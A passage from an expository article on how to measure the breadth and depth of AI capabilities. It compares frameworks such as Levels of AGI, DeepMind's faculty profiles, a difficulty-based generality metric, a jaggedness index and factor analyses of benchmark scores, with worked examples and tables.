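| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions from logical principles |
| Metacognition | Knowing, monitoring and controlling one's own thinking |
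| Executive functions | Planning, inhibition and flexible thinking |
| Problem solving | Finding solutions to problems in particular domains |
| Social cognition | Interpreting social information and responding suitably |

DeepMind's list divides abilities differently from the AGI Score, which would affect any count of the areas a system handles well enough. Vision and hearing are separate domains in the AGI Score, but both fall under perception in DeepMind's list. Mathematics is a domain in the AGI Score but has no faculty of its own in DeepMind's list. Social cognition is one of DeepMind's ten faculties, while Hendrycks and colleagues spread social skills over several domains and give only 2 points out of 100 to understanding what other people think.

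Burnell and colleagues propose a profile of percentiles, with an estimate of the uncertainty in each, rather than a total. A system above the human median in all ten faculties would probably do well in many real settings, but one below the median in even one faculty would likely struggle in some. This approach treats a weakness as serious however strong the system is elsewhere, whereas a total lets strengths partly make up for it.

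The proposal is a plan for measurement, illustrated with profiles of hypothetical systems. Many of the tests do not exist yet. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and they want new tests to stay private so that developers cannot train models on the questions.

The two frameworks also differ on workarounds. A model that retains nothing between conversations can be given a very long record of past work, and one that misremembers facts can look them up with a search tool. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions" that hide a missing ability and give a brittle illusion of generality. They argue that a long record takes a lot of computation to process and cannot replace memory on tasks that last for days or weeks. Burnell and colleagues focus on what a system accomplishes rather than how, and would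 test it with all its built-in tools. An assistant with a good search tool could therefore get a better result from DeepMind's method. That method is more useful to somebody who will use the assistant with its tools, but it reveals less about what will happen when a tool is missing or the workaround can't handle a task.

### Present coverage and the ability to learn

Both frameworks mainly measure what a system can do at the time of the test. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that intelligence lies in how efficiently a system acquires new skills, mainly because developers can produce skill at almost any chosen task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. A high score may therefore be weak evidence of how the system would handle a task nobody prepared it for.

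Nobody is born knowing how to play chess, so a strong human player must have learned, and the same ability to learn would help with many other things. A chess program may owe its strength to the engineers who designed it. In that case, Chollet attributes the intelligence to the engineers' work rather than to the program it produced. A fair comparison between two learners has to account for what each knew at the start, how much experience it received, and how far the new tasks differ from that experience. Chollet created the visual puzzles now known as ARC-AGI-1 to test learning that relies on little more than the knowledge people are born with.

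The invented systems can rank differently if we also count what they can learn. Suppose the Specialist can reach a score of 50 in a new area after a week of training, without getting worse at anything else, while the Generalist cannot learn at all. At a threshold of 50, the Specialist starts with one area against the Generalist's ten and matches it after nine weeks. If an eleventh area then becomes important, only the Specialist can add it.

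*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) argues that the field should replace AGI as its goal with the ability to learn. A system with superhuman adaptable intelligence could learn to exceed people at any task they can do, and could also learn useful tasks that they can't. The paper proposes measuring how fast a system acquires new skills. It rejects checklists of existing skills because the number of possible skills has no practical limit.

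Measuring how fast a system learns still requires someone to choose and weight the tasks it is tested on, just as measuring breadth directly requires someone to choose and weight areas. The choice affects the result, because a system that learns programming languages in an hour may take months to learn to fold laundry. Goldfeder and colleagues limit their definition to tasks that have "utility" but leave open whether that means economic value, social agreement or something else.

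In practice, coverage and learning overlap. Uuk and colleagues describe *AI Dungeon*, a fantasy game built on the language model GPT-3. Players found that with suitable prompts they could use the game for other purposes and draw on the model's wider abilities. Such a system can often take on a new task from an instruction or a few examples, but it may not keep the new skill. GPT-5, for example, scored zero on long-term memory storage. A system that has to be taught a company's filing rules again every morning is adaptable, but it does not learn in the sense of retaining new skills.

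The choice between the two notions can decide whether a system counts as AGI. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, considers the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held under definitions based on performance, failed under those based on psychological test profiles or learning efficiency, and was unresolved under those based on economic value. Aguilera Briones alone chose and scored the definitions, so other judges might reach different results for some of them.

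### Whether people are general

Most definitions of AGI take people as the model of a general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues call humans the only existing example. Goldfeder and colleagues deny that people are general. They argue that evolution made humans good at the tasks that mattered for survival, and that we feel general because we cannot perceive our blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever, plays far worse than an ordinary computer can. Goldfeder and colleagues say we call him good at chess only because we compare him with other people.

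Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied in December 2025 that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence would mean acting well in every environment that a computer could simulate, and nobody claims that people can do that. Hassabis considers the brain general because, with enough time, memory and data, it could learn anything computable.

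Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, even if the brain could in principle compute anything. This is a good reply to the claim about what brains could do in ideal conditions, but a weaker reply to the more modest claim that people can learn an unusually wide range of the tasks they care about. Goldfeder and colleagues accept the modest claim when they describe human adaptability as incredible, but they refuse to call it general.

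Carlsen's case is mainly about depth. A person's breadth, like an AI system's, depends on the threshold. In chess, millions of people pass if the threshold is the level of a competent club player, but no one passes if it is the play of the best chess programs. Computers have raised the highest level available in some areas without making people any worse at them.

How broad a system looks also depends on which tasks are on the list. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that humans cannot detect electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and that most human plans would fail in the deep sea or in interstellar space. People would look very limited on a list of a dolphin's tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel still accept that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. So people can be much more general than a chess program without being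 general in any absolute sense, and a system could be broader than people on one reasonable list and narrower on another.

### A bundle of narrow models

Suppose an engineer takes ten narrow models, each scoring 100 in a different area, and adds a router, a program that sends each request to the right model. The combined system passes every threshold in all ten areas. By a simple count of areas passed, it is broader than the Generalist, although no part of it handles more than one area.

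One response is to accept the result. Under Burnell and colleagues' rule of testing whole systems, the bundle would count as one system, and they note that the human brain has specialised parts too. Goldfeder and colleagues favour building the strongest specialists and joining them into larger systems where necessary. They add that some models already send different inputs to different specialised internal parts. Eric Drexler's proposal for AI services has a similar structure. Whether one model or ten produced the answers makes no difference to a customer whose requests all fall within the ten areas.

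A bundle of specialist models may fail at jobs that span several areas. When translating a Spanish contract for a chemical plant, a translation model that knows no chemistry may choose the wrong sense of a technical word, and the chemistry model cannot catch the error because it cannot read Spanish. Ten areas can form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and testing each area separately covers none of these combinations. Hendrycks and colleagues note that understanding a film takes vision, hearing and working memory together, and some of their tests combine abilities for this reason. Burnell and colleagues include problem solving and social cognition partly to test such combinations. A count of areas is better evidence of useful breadth when the tests include jobs that combine areas.

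New areas are harder for the bundle, because the router has no suitable model for a request that falls outside all ten. The engineer can build an eleventh model, but by Chollet's argument the ability to learn then belongs to the engineer. If the bundle could train the new model itself, it would no longer differ from a single general learner in this respect.

A simple router can sort requests that arrive with clear labels. But a router that had to divide an unfamiliar job into parts, choose a model for each and detect contradictions between the results would need some competence in every area, so the engineer would still have to build a fairly general system.

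## Ratings and formulas that use both dimensions

A depth score covers only one area, and counting the areas a system handles requires first choosing a level of depth. Several research groups have therefore proposed ratings or formulas that use the whole capability profile. These measure different things and can rank the same systems differently.

### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues introduced the Levels of AGI in 2023 and have since revised them. They wanted a shared vocabulary like the levels of driving automation, which help people discuss progress and policy on self-driving cars. They give each system a performance level from 0 to 5 and label it "narrow" or "general". Narrow systems do a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while general systems do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

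| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
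| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None |

The examples date from 2023, and their placement is approximate. Amazon Mechanical Turk is an online marketplace where people do small jobs for pay, so its breadth comes from people rather than AI. Level 4 was "Virtuoso" in the original paper. A general system at level 5 would be an artificial superintelligence.

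Morris and colleagues define a general system's level as the minimum it reaches over most tasks. A "Competent AGI" must match at least the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and it may be far better at some of them. They therefore rated ChatGPT "Emerging AGI" overall in 2023, even though it wrote short essays and simple code competently. They also listed leading language models under "Competent Narrow AI" for the few tasks the models did well, so one system can have two ratings. They recommend that developers publish a model's mixture of levels in its documentation.

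For levels 2 to 5, the rule can use the breadth count B(θ) from the previous section. The rating is the highest level whose threshold θ satisfies

B(θ) / n ≥ q

where n is the number of areas and q is the share that counts as "most". Under this rule, a few very high scores cannot raise the rating. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, noted in early 2026 that even the 2025 update of the paper rated AI systems Emerging rather than Competent. By then the systems could read more languages than any person and do coding tasks that took experts several hours. But Todd judged them worse than almost all humans at managing projects of more than a couple of days, navigating websites, and dealing with people who try to scam them. The first of these gaps has since narrowed, at least in software, as METR's November tests showed.

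The levels also help sort rival definitions of AGI. Morris and colleagues assign the Emerging level to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim that AGI had already arrived, Competent to Shanahan's definition, and Exceptional to OpenAI's. Other researchers have adopted the labels. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "AGI" to mean Competent AGI, which it describes as median human level on most cognitive tasks. That description is looser than the original, which compares systems with skilled adults.

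At the top level, greater depth may also bring greater breadth. Morris and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence might handle a wider range of tasks than lower levels of AGI, because a system that can do something no human can do, such as communicate with animals, outperforms all humans at it by definition. A list of areas drawn from human jobs would miss these extra tasks.

### What counts as "most tasks"

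Morris and colleagues leave three questions open: which tasks belong on the list, what share of them a system must pass, and whether some tasks, such as learning a new skill, should be required. They described what a benchmark might contain, including language, mathematics, spatial reasoning, social skills, learning and creativity, but did not propose one. Testers would keep adding tasks, because nobody can list everything a general intelligence might do. Testers could also show that a system hasn't reached a given level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. The AGI Score and DeepMind's ten faculties are later attempts to decide what belongs on such a list.

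The paper says that passing "the majority" of the benchmark at a given level is enough for practical purposes, but it also predicts that the required share will eventually be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100%, since people's abilities are uneven too. A system that reaches the 50th percentile in seven areas out of ten and the 20th in the others is Competent if a simple majority is enough, but only Emerging if the share must be 90%.

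In the audit, Aguilera Briones credits the framework with making generality an explicit dimension and keeping autonomy separate from capability. Aguilera Briones gives it only partial marks for the link between percentiles and levels, which needs further specification, and for revisions, because there is no fixed procedure for changing the levels or the benchmark. The laboratory that wrote the framework still makes those choices, and it also builds some of the systems the framework rates.

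### Degrees of breadth

The Levels of AGI framework has six levels for depth but only two categories for breadth. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object that generality comes in degrees, and that forecasting an AI agent's impact requires knowing how narrow or general it is. They propose five grades of generality, plus a zero for a system that cannot do any task.

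| Grade | What the agent can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Single speciality | Master one task, with no transfer even to close relatives | AlphaGo |
| 2: Task domain mastery | Master a closely related set of tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
| 3: Multiple task domain mastery | Succeed in domains that need different cognitive abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| 4: Majority task domain mastery | Succeed in most human cognitive domains | None given |
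| 5: Fully general | Do the entire range of human cognitive tasks | None given |

Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, compare the two schemes and describe generality in the Levels of AGI as binary. The table does have only two columns for generality, but Morris and colleagues define it as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level, and that range can be any size. The columns don't show how wide the range is. AlphaGo and a self-driving car both go in the narrow column, although driving involves many more kinds of task than Go.

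Kasirzadeh and Gabriel restore some of the missing detail, but they don't specify how well an agent must perform to have "mastered" a domain. They put ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the same grade, even though they rate Claude, which could use tools, higher on their other three dimensions: autonomy, effect on its environment, and complexity of goals. Grade 3 also covers a very wide range, from two domains to half of all domains.

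The running example shows how much these grades depend on the threshold. At 50, the Generalist passes all ten areas and gets grade 5, provided the ten areas cover all human cognitive work. The Uneven System passes five and gets grade 3, because half is not a majority. At 15, the Uneven System also gets grade 5. At 90, it still gets grade 3, while the Generalist drops to zero.

A scale with more grades would be finer but would still need cut-offs. Todd points out that breadth and depth are both continuous, so any cut-off for "general enough" is ultimately arbitrary, though he considers the human level a natural one.

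### The generality metric

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues wanted to measure the generality of a single agent without relying on a list of areas or a population of other agents. The variance of an agent's scores across tasks, which is the obvious measure, depends on how researchers group the questions.

Their example has two agents that each answer 15 of 24 questions correctly. With the questions in six groups of four, Agent A's scores have a variance of 0.016 and Agent B's a variance of 0.203, so Agent A looks more general. But sorting the same questions into four subject areas shows that Agent A fails every question in one area. Agent A also makes mistakes at every level of difficulty, while Agent B reliably solves the easy questions and fails mostly on the harder ones.

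Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore use difficulty in place of areas. They call an agent fully general if it solves every task up to some difficulty, however low. The calculation has six steps:

1. Give each task a difficulty, h. This can come from the task itself, such as the number of items to remember, or from how other agents performed on it.
2. Find ψ(h), the share of tasks of difficulty h that the agent solves. The graph of ψ(h) against h is the agent characteristic curve.
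3. Find the area under the curve, Ψ = ∫ψ(h)dh. This is the agent's capability.
4. Find the moment, M = ∫hψ(h)dh, which gives more weight to success on difficult tasks.
5. Calculate the spread, S = √(2M − Ψ²).
6. Take the reciprocal, 1/S. This is the agent's generality.

The formula for spread compares the agent with an ideal agent of the same capability, which solves everything up to difficulty Ψ and nothing beyond it. The average difficulty of an agent's successes is M/Ψ. For the ideal agent this average is Ψ/2, so 2M/Ψ − Ψ is zero. If some successes move from easier tasks to harder ones, M rises while Ψ stays the same, making the difference positive. Multiplying the difference by Ψ and taking the square root puts the result in the same units as difficulty.

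An agent that solves every task up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder has a capability of 5 and a moment of 5²/2 = 12.5, so its spread is √(25 − 25) = 0. An agent that solves half of the tasks at every difficulty up to 10 also has a capability of 5, but its moment is 0.5 × 10²/2 = 25, so its spread is √(50 − 25) = 5. The table also includes a more unusual agent that fails all the easy tasks and solves all the hard ones.

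| What the agent solves | Capability Ψ | Moment M | Spread S | Generality 1/S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to 5 | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | Infinite |
| Half of everything up to 10 | 5 | 25 | 5 | 0.20 |
| Nothing up to 5, everything from 5 to 10 | 5 | 37.5 | 7.07 | 0.14 |

If every difficulty from 0 to 10 has the same number of tasks, all three agents get 50% on the test. Anyone who knows a task's difficulty can predict with certainty whether two of them will solve it, but can only guess about the agent that solves half the tasks at every difficulty. If the agent with no spread solves a task, it will solve every easier one. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* compares knowing such an agent's limit with knowing that a high jumper clears every bar up to two metres. Knowing only that the jumper clears 85% of attempts is much less useful, because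 it doesn't show how high the bars were.

METR's time horizons use a similar curve, in which task length measures difficulty and the parameter b sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. A larger b means a smaller spread on a logarithmic scale of task length, so if two systems have the same horizon, the one with the larger b is more general in this sense.

Spread has the same units as difficulty, so measuring difficulty in minutes instead of hours would multiply spread by 60 and divide generality by 60. To compare different tests, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues use a normalised version of generality that runs from −1 to 1. An agent that solves every task up to some difficulty and none above it scores 1. An agent whose success is unrelated to difficulty scores 0, and one that solves only the hardest tasks scores −1.

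### Results for people, animals and machines

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the metric to a wide range of existing and new data. In the results below, the correlation shows whether the more capable agents also tended to be more general.

| Test | Agents | Mean normalised generality | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze puzzles | 496 people | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Letter series | 48 people, 12 programs | 0.41 | 0.32 |
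| Recognising distorted objects | People, macaques, 6 neural networks | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Remembering odours | 10 rats | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Physical reasoning | 53 orangutans | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| Atari video games | 23 AI systems | 0.88 | −0.01 |

The paper reports thirteen such correlations, and nine of them lie between −0.17 and 0.16, so on most tests an agent's capability gave little indication of its generality. The main exception is object recognition, at 0.92, but the experiment's design may have produced that result. It covered only a small range of difficulties, so an agent that did well on nearly all of them could not have a very uneven curve.

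The maze results also show how the metric differs from Spearman's *g*. The data contained no dominant general factor, since no factor explained more than about 12% of the variation between people, yet some people were very general, solving almost every maze up to a certain difficulty. About 13% of participants did worse on easy mazes than on hard ones. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest that some of them used strategies that suit only certain mazes, such as staying near the middle.

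The letter-series test involved predicting or filling in letters in a sequence. Two simple programs built around arithmetic progressions had high capability but were less general than most people. They could solve some difficult series that followed such progressions, but not easier ones that followed other patterns.

The rats had to tell a new odour from ones they had already smelled, with up to 72 odours in a session. Researchers usually score this test by counting how many correct answers a rat gives in a row, which assumes that its memory works perfectly up to a limit and then fails. But the rats' accuracy stayed nearly flat as the number of odours grew. They made mistakes with few odours to remember and still succeeded with many, which casts doubt on a fixed limit.

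### The choice of difficulty scale

The metric does not need a list of areas, but it does need a difficulty scale, and the choice of scale can change the results. The clearest example involves 419 programs that sort 150 iris flowers into three species by petal and sepal measurements. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues rated each flower's difficulty in two ways. On the neighbour scale, a flower is difficult if many of the ten flowers most similar to it belong to other species. On the tree scale, it is difficult if a decision tree needs many yes-or-no questions to identify it.

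| | Neighbour scale | Tree scale |
|---|---|---|
| Mean normalised generality | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Correlation with capability | −0.32 | 0.11 |
| Most capable program | A neural network | A linear discriminant |
| Most general program | A decision tree with naive Bayes | A support vector machine |

Both analyses used the same programs and the same answers, yet the correlation changed sign and different programs ranked highest. Each scale reflects a reasonable idea of what makes a flower hard to classify.

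If a difficulty scale is built from the agents' own results, so that a task counts as easy because most of them solved it, success will tend to fall as difficulty rises simply because of how the scale was built. This may partly explain why the orangutans and the video-game systems, whose scales came from comparisons with other agents' results, have much higher average generality than the people solving mazes.

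*Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) uses an algorithmic measure of difficulty to draw characteristic curves for 12 language models. The measure is less objective than it may sound, because it depends on a reference machine and the paper uses language models for that role. When Phi-4-14B-reasoning replaced Qwen3-14B as the reference, the difficulties increased and a few tasks could no longer be assigned a certified difficulty.

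*On the Measure of a Model* (2025) argues that generality is nevertheless necessary for any coherent evaluation, because a plain average changes arbitrarily with the choice of tasks. Adding a hundred easy questions to a test raises almost everyone's average, while capability and spread should barely change because they account for difficulty. This is a good argument against plain averages, but the iris results show that the choice of difficulty scale can be arbitrary too. A result is much more convincing if it holds on several reasonable scales than if it appears on only one.

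### The jaggedness index

Morris, Altman and colleagues measure unevenness between areas instead of between difficulties. Their jaggedness index starts with the z-scores described earlier, which show how many standard deviations a system is above or below the human average in each task. It then measures how far apart those z-scores are:

J = √( (1/N) × Σ(zᵢ′ − z̄′)² )

Here N is the number of tasks, zᵢ′ is the z-score for task i, limited to the range −C to C, and z̄′ is the average of these limited scores. J is their standard deviation. The limit stops one vastly superhuman score from dominating the index and prevents infinite values for tasks that no human can do. The paper uses C = 3 as an example.

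J is zero if a system is above people by the same amount on every task, or below them by the same amount on every task. For example, a system two standard deviations below the human average at everything is perfectly smooth, and so is one two standard deviations above. People have strengths and weaknesses too, so a "smooth" system has the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses as people, and its scores can still vary from test to test.

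Morris, Altman and colleagues illustrate the index with the AIME 2025 mathematics contest and the ARC-AGI-1 visual puzzles.

| Model | Contest z-score | Puzzle z-score | Average | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The newer model is better on average and less jagged, because it improved much more on the puzzles. Morris, Altman and colleagues present this as a simplified example of the method, and it is weak evidence that Gemini models in general were becoming less jagged. With two tasks, J is half the gap between the two z-scores, so a different pair of tests could give a very different result.

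The two tests also use different comparison groups. If ordinary adults had taken the contest instead of strong mathematics students, the models' contest z-scores and both values of J would probably have been much higher. Even a model with full marks on both tests would appear jagged, with a J of 0.47, because full marks give a z-score of 2.50 in the contest but only 1.57 in the puzzles.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) suggests another measure of unevenness, the standard deviation of a system's error rates divided by their average. On the contest and the puzzles, this ratio is 0.66 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.67 for Gemini 3 Pro. By this measure the newer model was no smoother, because its error rates fell by about the same proportion on both tests.

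The paper mainly examines the difference between benchmark scores and what users experience. A typical benchmark gives each kind of task equal weight, however common it is. In the paper's model, the largest regions of the task space are also the least reliable, and users encounter them more often. In the simplest version of the model, the error variance users face is twice what the benchmark indicates. Morris, Altman and colleagues likewise want to compare measured jaggedness with the jaggedness users perceive, which may also depend on how well people write prompts.

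### The three invented systems

These measures differ on which system in the running example is best. To calculate jaggedness, we convert each percentile to a z-score, assuming that human performance follows a normal distribution. The Specialist's percentile of 100 would give an infinite z-score, so we cap it at 3.

| System | Average score | Jaggedness J | Levels of AGI rating |
|---|---|---|---|
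| The Specialist | 14.5 | 1.39 | Superhuman Narrow |
| The Generalist | 55 | 0 | Competent General |
| The Uneven System | 57.5 | 1.24 | Emerging General |

The Uneven System has the highest average, but its general rating is a level below the Generalist's because it reaches the 50th percentile in exactly half of the areas, and the rating requires "most". Its five scores of 95 make up for its five scores of 20 in the average but not in the rating.

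That rating is also unstable. If the Uneven System improved from 20 to 95 in one weak area, it would pass the 90th percentile in six of ten areas. Under a simple majority rule, it would jump from Emerging to Expert, skipping Competent. If the required share were 90%, it would stay at Emerging until it had improved in four of its five weak areas.

Morris, Altman and colleagues describe the rating as a floor that a system can exceed in some areas, and they recommend also reporting how jagged its abilities are. How much the floor guarantees depends on the definition of "most". If it means a simple majority, a system could be a Competent AGI and still be hopeless in four areas out of ten.

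Switching between two reasonable limits can change which system has the higher jaggedness score. Morris, Altman and colleagues suggest tying the limit to the 99th or the 99.9th percentile of human performance, which correspond to z-scores of about 2.3 and 3.1. The Uneven System's J is 1.24 with either limit, because none of its scores reach even the lower one. The Specialist's J is about 1.18 with the lower limit and 1.42 with the higher one.

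Rating the Specialist "Superhuman Narrow" also assumes that its scores of 5, measured against skilled adults, fall below the Emerging level. That level has no percentile and requires only that a system match an unskilled person. If the scores meet it, the Specialist would also qualify as Emerging General, the same general rating as the Uneven System.

### Coverage and evenness

"Levels of AGI" measures generality by coverage, the number of areas a system handles at a given level, while the generality metric measures evenness across difficulties. Two researchers can therefore call a system "general" and mean different things.

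The two can come apart completely. Suppose a test has ten areas, each with the same number of tasks at every difficulty from 0 to 10, and three systems that solve every task in the areas they cover and none elsewhere. A system that covers one area solves 10% of the tasks at each difficulty, and one that covers nine solves 90%. When the success rate is a constant c up to difficulty q, the formula for spread simplifies to

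S = q√(c(1 − c))

| Areas covered | Capability Ψ | Spread S | Generality 1/S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 1 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 5 of 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 9 of 10 | 9 | 3 | 0.33 |

The systems that cover one area and nine areas are equally "general", and both are more "general" than the one that covers five. The normalised version gives all three a score of 0, because difficulty does not predict what any of them can do. Their capability scores do differ, so anyone using the metric should report both capability and generality. A reader would still need to know how the test was built to work out how many areas each system covers.

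A system can also have perfect evenness but poor coverage. One that answers only the simplest questions in all ten areas has no spread, but it might not match the median skilled adult in any of them. On a test of only chess problems, a program that solved every problem up to some difficulty would count as fully general, even if it could do nothing else.

But evenness can reveal a kind of specialisation that coverage hides. If letter series counted as a single area, the two arithmetic programs could pass it because of their high capability. Only their uneven curves show that they fail on simple series with unfamiliar patterns. A list of areas would reveal this only if its designers had separated the patterns in advance.

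The ten scores in the running example don't measure evenness, because they don't show which tasks each system solved. The Generalist might score 55 in translation because it handles all everyday texts and fails on technical ones, or because it makes serious mistakes in a random selection of both. In the first case, a user could rely on it for letters and menus and hire a translator for contracts. In the second, somebody would have to check every page.

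## Whether strength in one area brings strength in others

Real language models' scores in different areas mostly rise together, although in principle they could take any values, as those of the three invented systems do. A model that beats its rivals at science questions usually beats them at coding and mathematics too. Epoch AI compared how models rank on pairs of benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean the same order on both. The figure was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

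Two different worlds could produce this pattern. In the first, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves the model at all of them. In the second, the abilities are unrelated, and models get better at all of them because developers work on each one separately. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls the first world "deep" and the second "contingent" ("deep" here does not refer to depth in one area). If the first is closer to the truth, a language model improved enough in one area should become broad without further effort; otherwise, it could stay narrow indefinitely.

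### Looking for a common factor

Researchers look for a common factor with much the same method that psychologists use to study Spearman's *g*, with models in place of people:

1. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
2. Rescale each column to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that every benchmark counts equally.
3. Calculate the correlation between each pair of columns.
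4. Find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. This is the first principal component, and its share of the total variance shows how far one number can stand in for the whole table.

If K benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, that share is

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

The first principal component would account for 1/12, or about 8%, of the variance in twelve unrelated benchmarks, and 100% in twelve perfectly correlated ones. In *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), the average correlation among twelve benchmarks is 0.79. The formula predicts a share of 81% for that average, and the measured share was 79.4%. Factor analysis, a related method, first sets aside the variance unique to each benchmark, so its percentages have a different base and tend not to match those for principal components.

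Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, applied the method to 77 openly available models and eight benchmarks. The first component captured nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three about 97%. The second gave most weight to mathematics and coding, and the third to programming. Within each model family, the first component rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute. They also predicted GPT-4's performance on multi-step agent tests using only the standard benchmark scores of weaker models. This is better evidence of a common ability than the percentages of variance are, because the agent tests were not used to build the components.

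Other large samples give similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75% of the variance in scores across 156 models and ten benchmarks. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) reports that a general factor accounts for 66% across 591 models and twelve tests, compared with 40–50% in typical studies of people.

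The comparison with people makes the models' common factor look stronger than it is. Random error lowers correlations, and the models' tests had very little of it because they were long. The median test had 300 questions, so many that a person would tire and answer poorly. Counting only the six shortest tests lowers the average correlation from 0.73 to 0.63. The tests also overlapped. Three of them covered general knowledge and correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99, while none covered spatial ability.

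The factor can be much smaller with different tests. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 54 open models text versions of 13 psychological tasks, such as repeating digits backwards or spotting when a letter matches the one shown two steps earlier. The first component explained only 39% of the variance. By the formula above, that means an average correlation of about 0.34, less than half of what Zhu found on the standard benchmarks. Epoch AI's own analysis used a wide set of recent benchmarks and estimated missing scores. It found that the first component explained about half the variance.

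### Time, size and shared training

Part of the common factor is progress over time. A table that mixes models from 2020 with models from 2026 will show strong correlations between almost any two tests, because the newer models do better on both. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.88 between capability and release date across 757 models. Size has a similar effect, since larger models tend to do better at everything.

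Several researchers have therefore subtracted the score that a model's release date or size would predict, and looked at what remained. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, and Zhu used release date. Hou and colleagues used size, as did Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*.

| Study | Sample | Subtracted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
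| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 tests | Release date | 90% of variance | 77% |
| Zhu | 96 model configurations, 12 tests | Release date | 74.5% of shared variance | 59.6% |
| Hou and colleagues | 54 models, 13 tasks | Size | 39% of variance | 27% |
| Kearns | 4,395 models, 19 tasks | Size | Average correlation 0.64 | 0.48 |

The common factor shrinks after each adjustment but doesn't disappear. Among models of the same age or size, those that are better at one thing still tend to be better at others. Adjusting for date may even remove too much. Zhu points out that later models also benefit from better data and training methods, so the adjustment removes real gains in ability as well as the correlation due only to timing.

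Kearns goes further and argues that the dominant factor only reflects model size. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance and correlated with the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. When Kearns included size in the analysis and also stretched the scores near the top and bottom of the scale, the largest factor fell to 41%, with a second at 36%. But stretching the scores without including size gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%. The stretching therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor, and the fall in correlations from 0.64 to 0.48 is a fairer estimate of how much size explains.

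The effect of shared training on correlations between test scores is harder to remove. Krakauer notes that language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text and that laboratories tune them against known benchmarks, neither of which has a real counterpart in testing people. Suppose three developers spend 1, 2 and 3 million dollars on coding lessons and the same amounts on translation lessons, and each million adds 30 points in that subject. The three models will score 30, 60 and 90 in both subjects, a perfect correlation, even though the coding lessons did nothing for translation. No analysis of finished models' scores can distinguish this case from one in which the skills help each other. Telling them apart would require training a model on coding alone and checking whether its translation improved.

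Models score high on the second, smaller component in Epoch AI's data if they are relatively good at work as an agent, such as operating a computer, and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models were at the high end and OpenAI's models at the low end. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this did not also make its models exceptional at mathematics. Epoch AI treats this as weak evidence for the contingent world. It is weak because the component was barely larger than random data would produce.

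Zhu tested this question by having a program predict models' scores on a benchmark it had not seen, using either one general factor or three factors. With the simple linear methods that worked best, three factors did slightly better on both tests of paid professional work and academic tests, but with methods based on decision trees, one factor did better. The professional tests did not form a factor of their own. Language models seem to share a strong common factor, with some smaller differences that don't match obvious subjects.

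One apparent sign of trade-offs between abilities is mostly a product of the calculation. After removing the first component from five benchmarks, Krakauer found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24, and took this as a sign of specialisation beneath the general factor. But once the common part is removed, the remainders of each model's five scores must roughly cancel out. With five equally weighted tests, that alone forces the average correlation to about −1/4. The individual pairs are more informative. Difficult mathematics and graduate-level science remained positively correlated (0.59), as did simple arithmetic problems and short programs (0.53).

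### Where unevenness comes from

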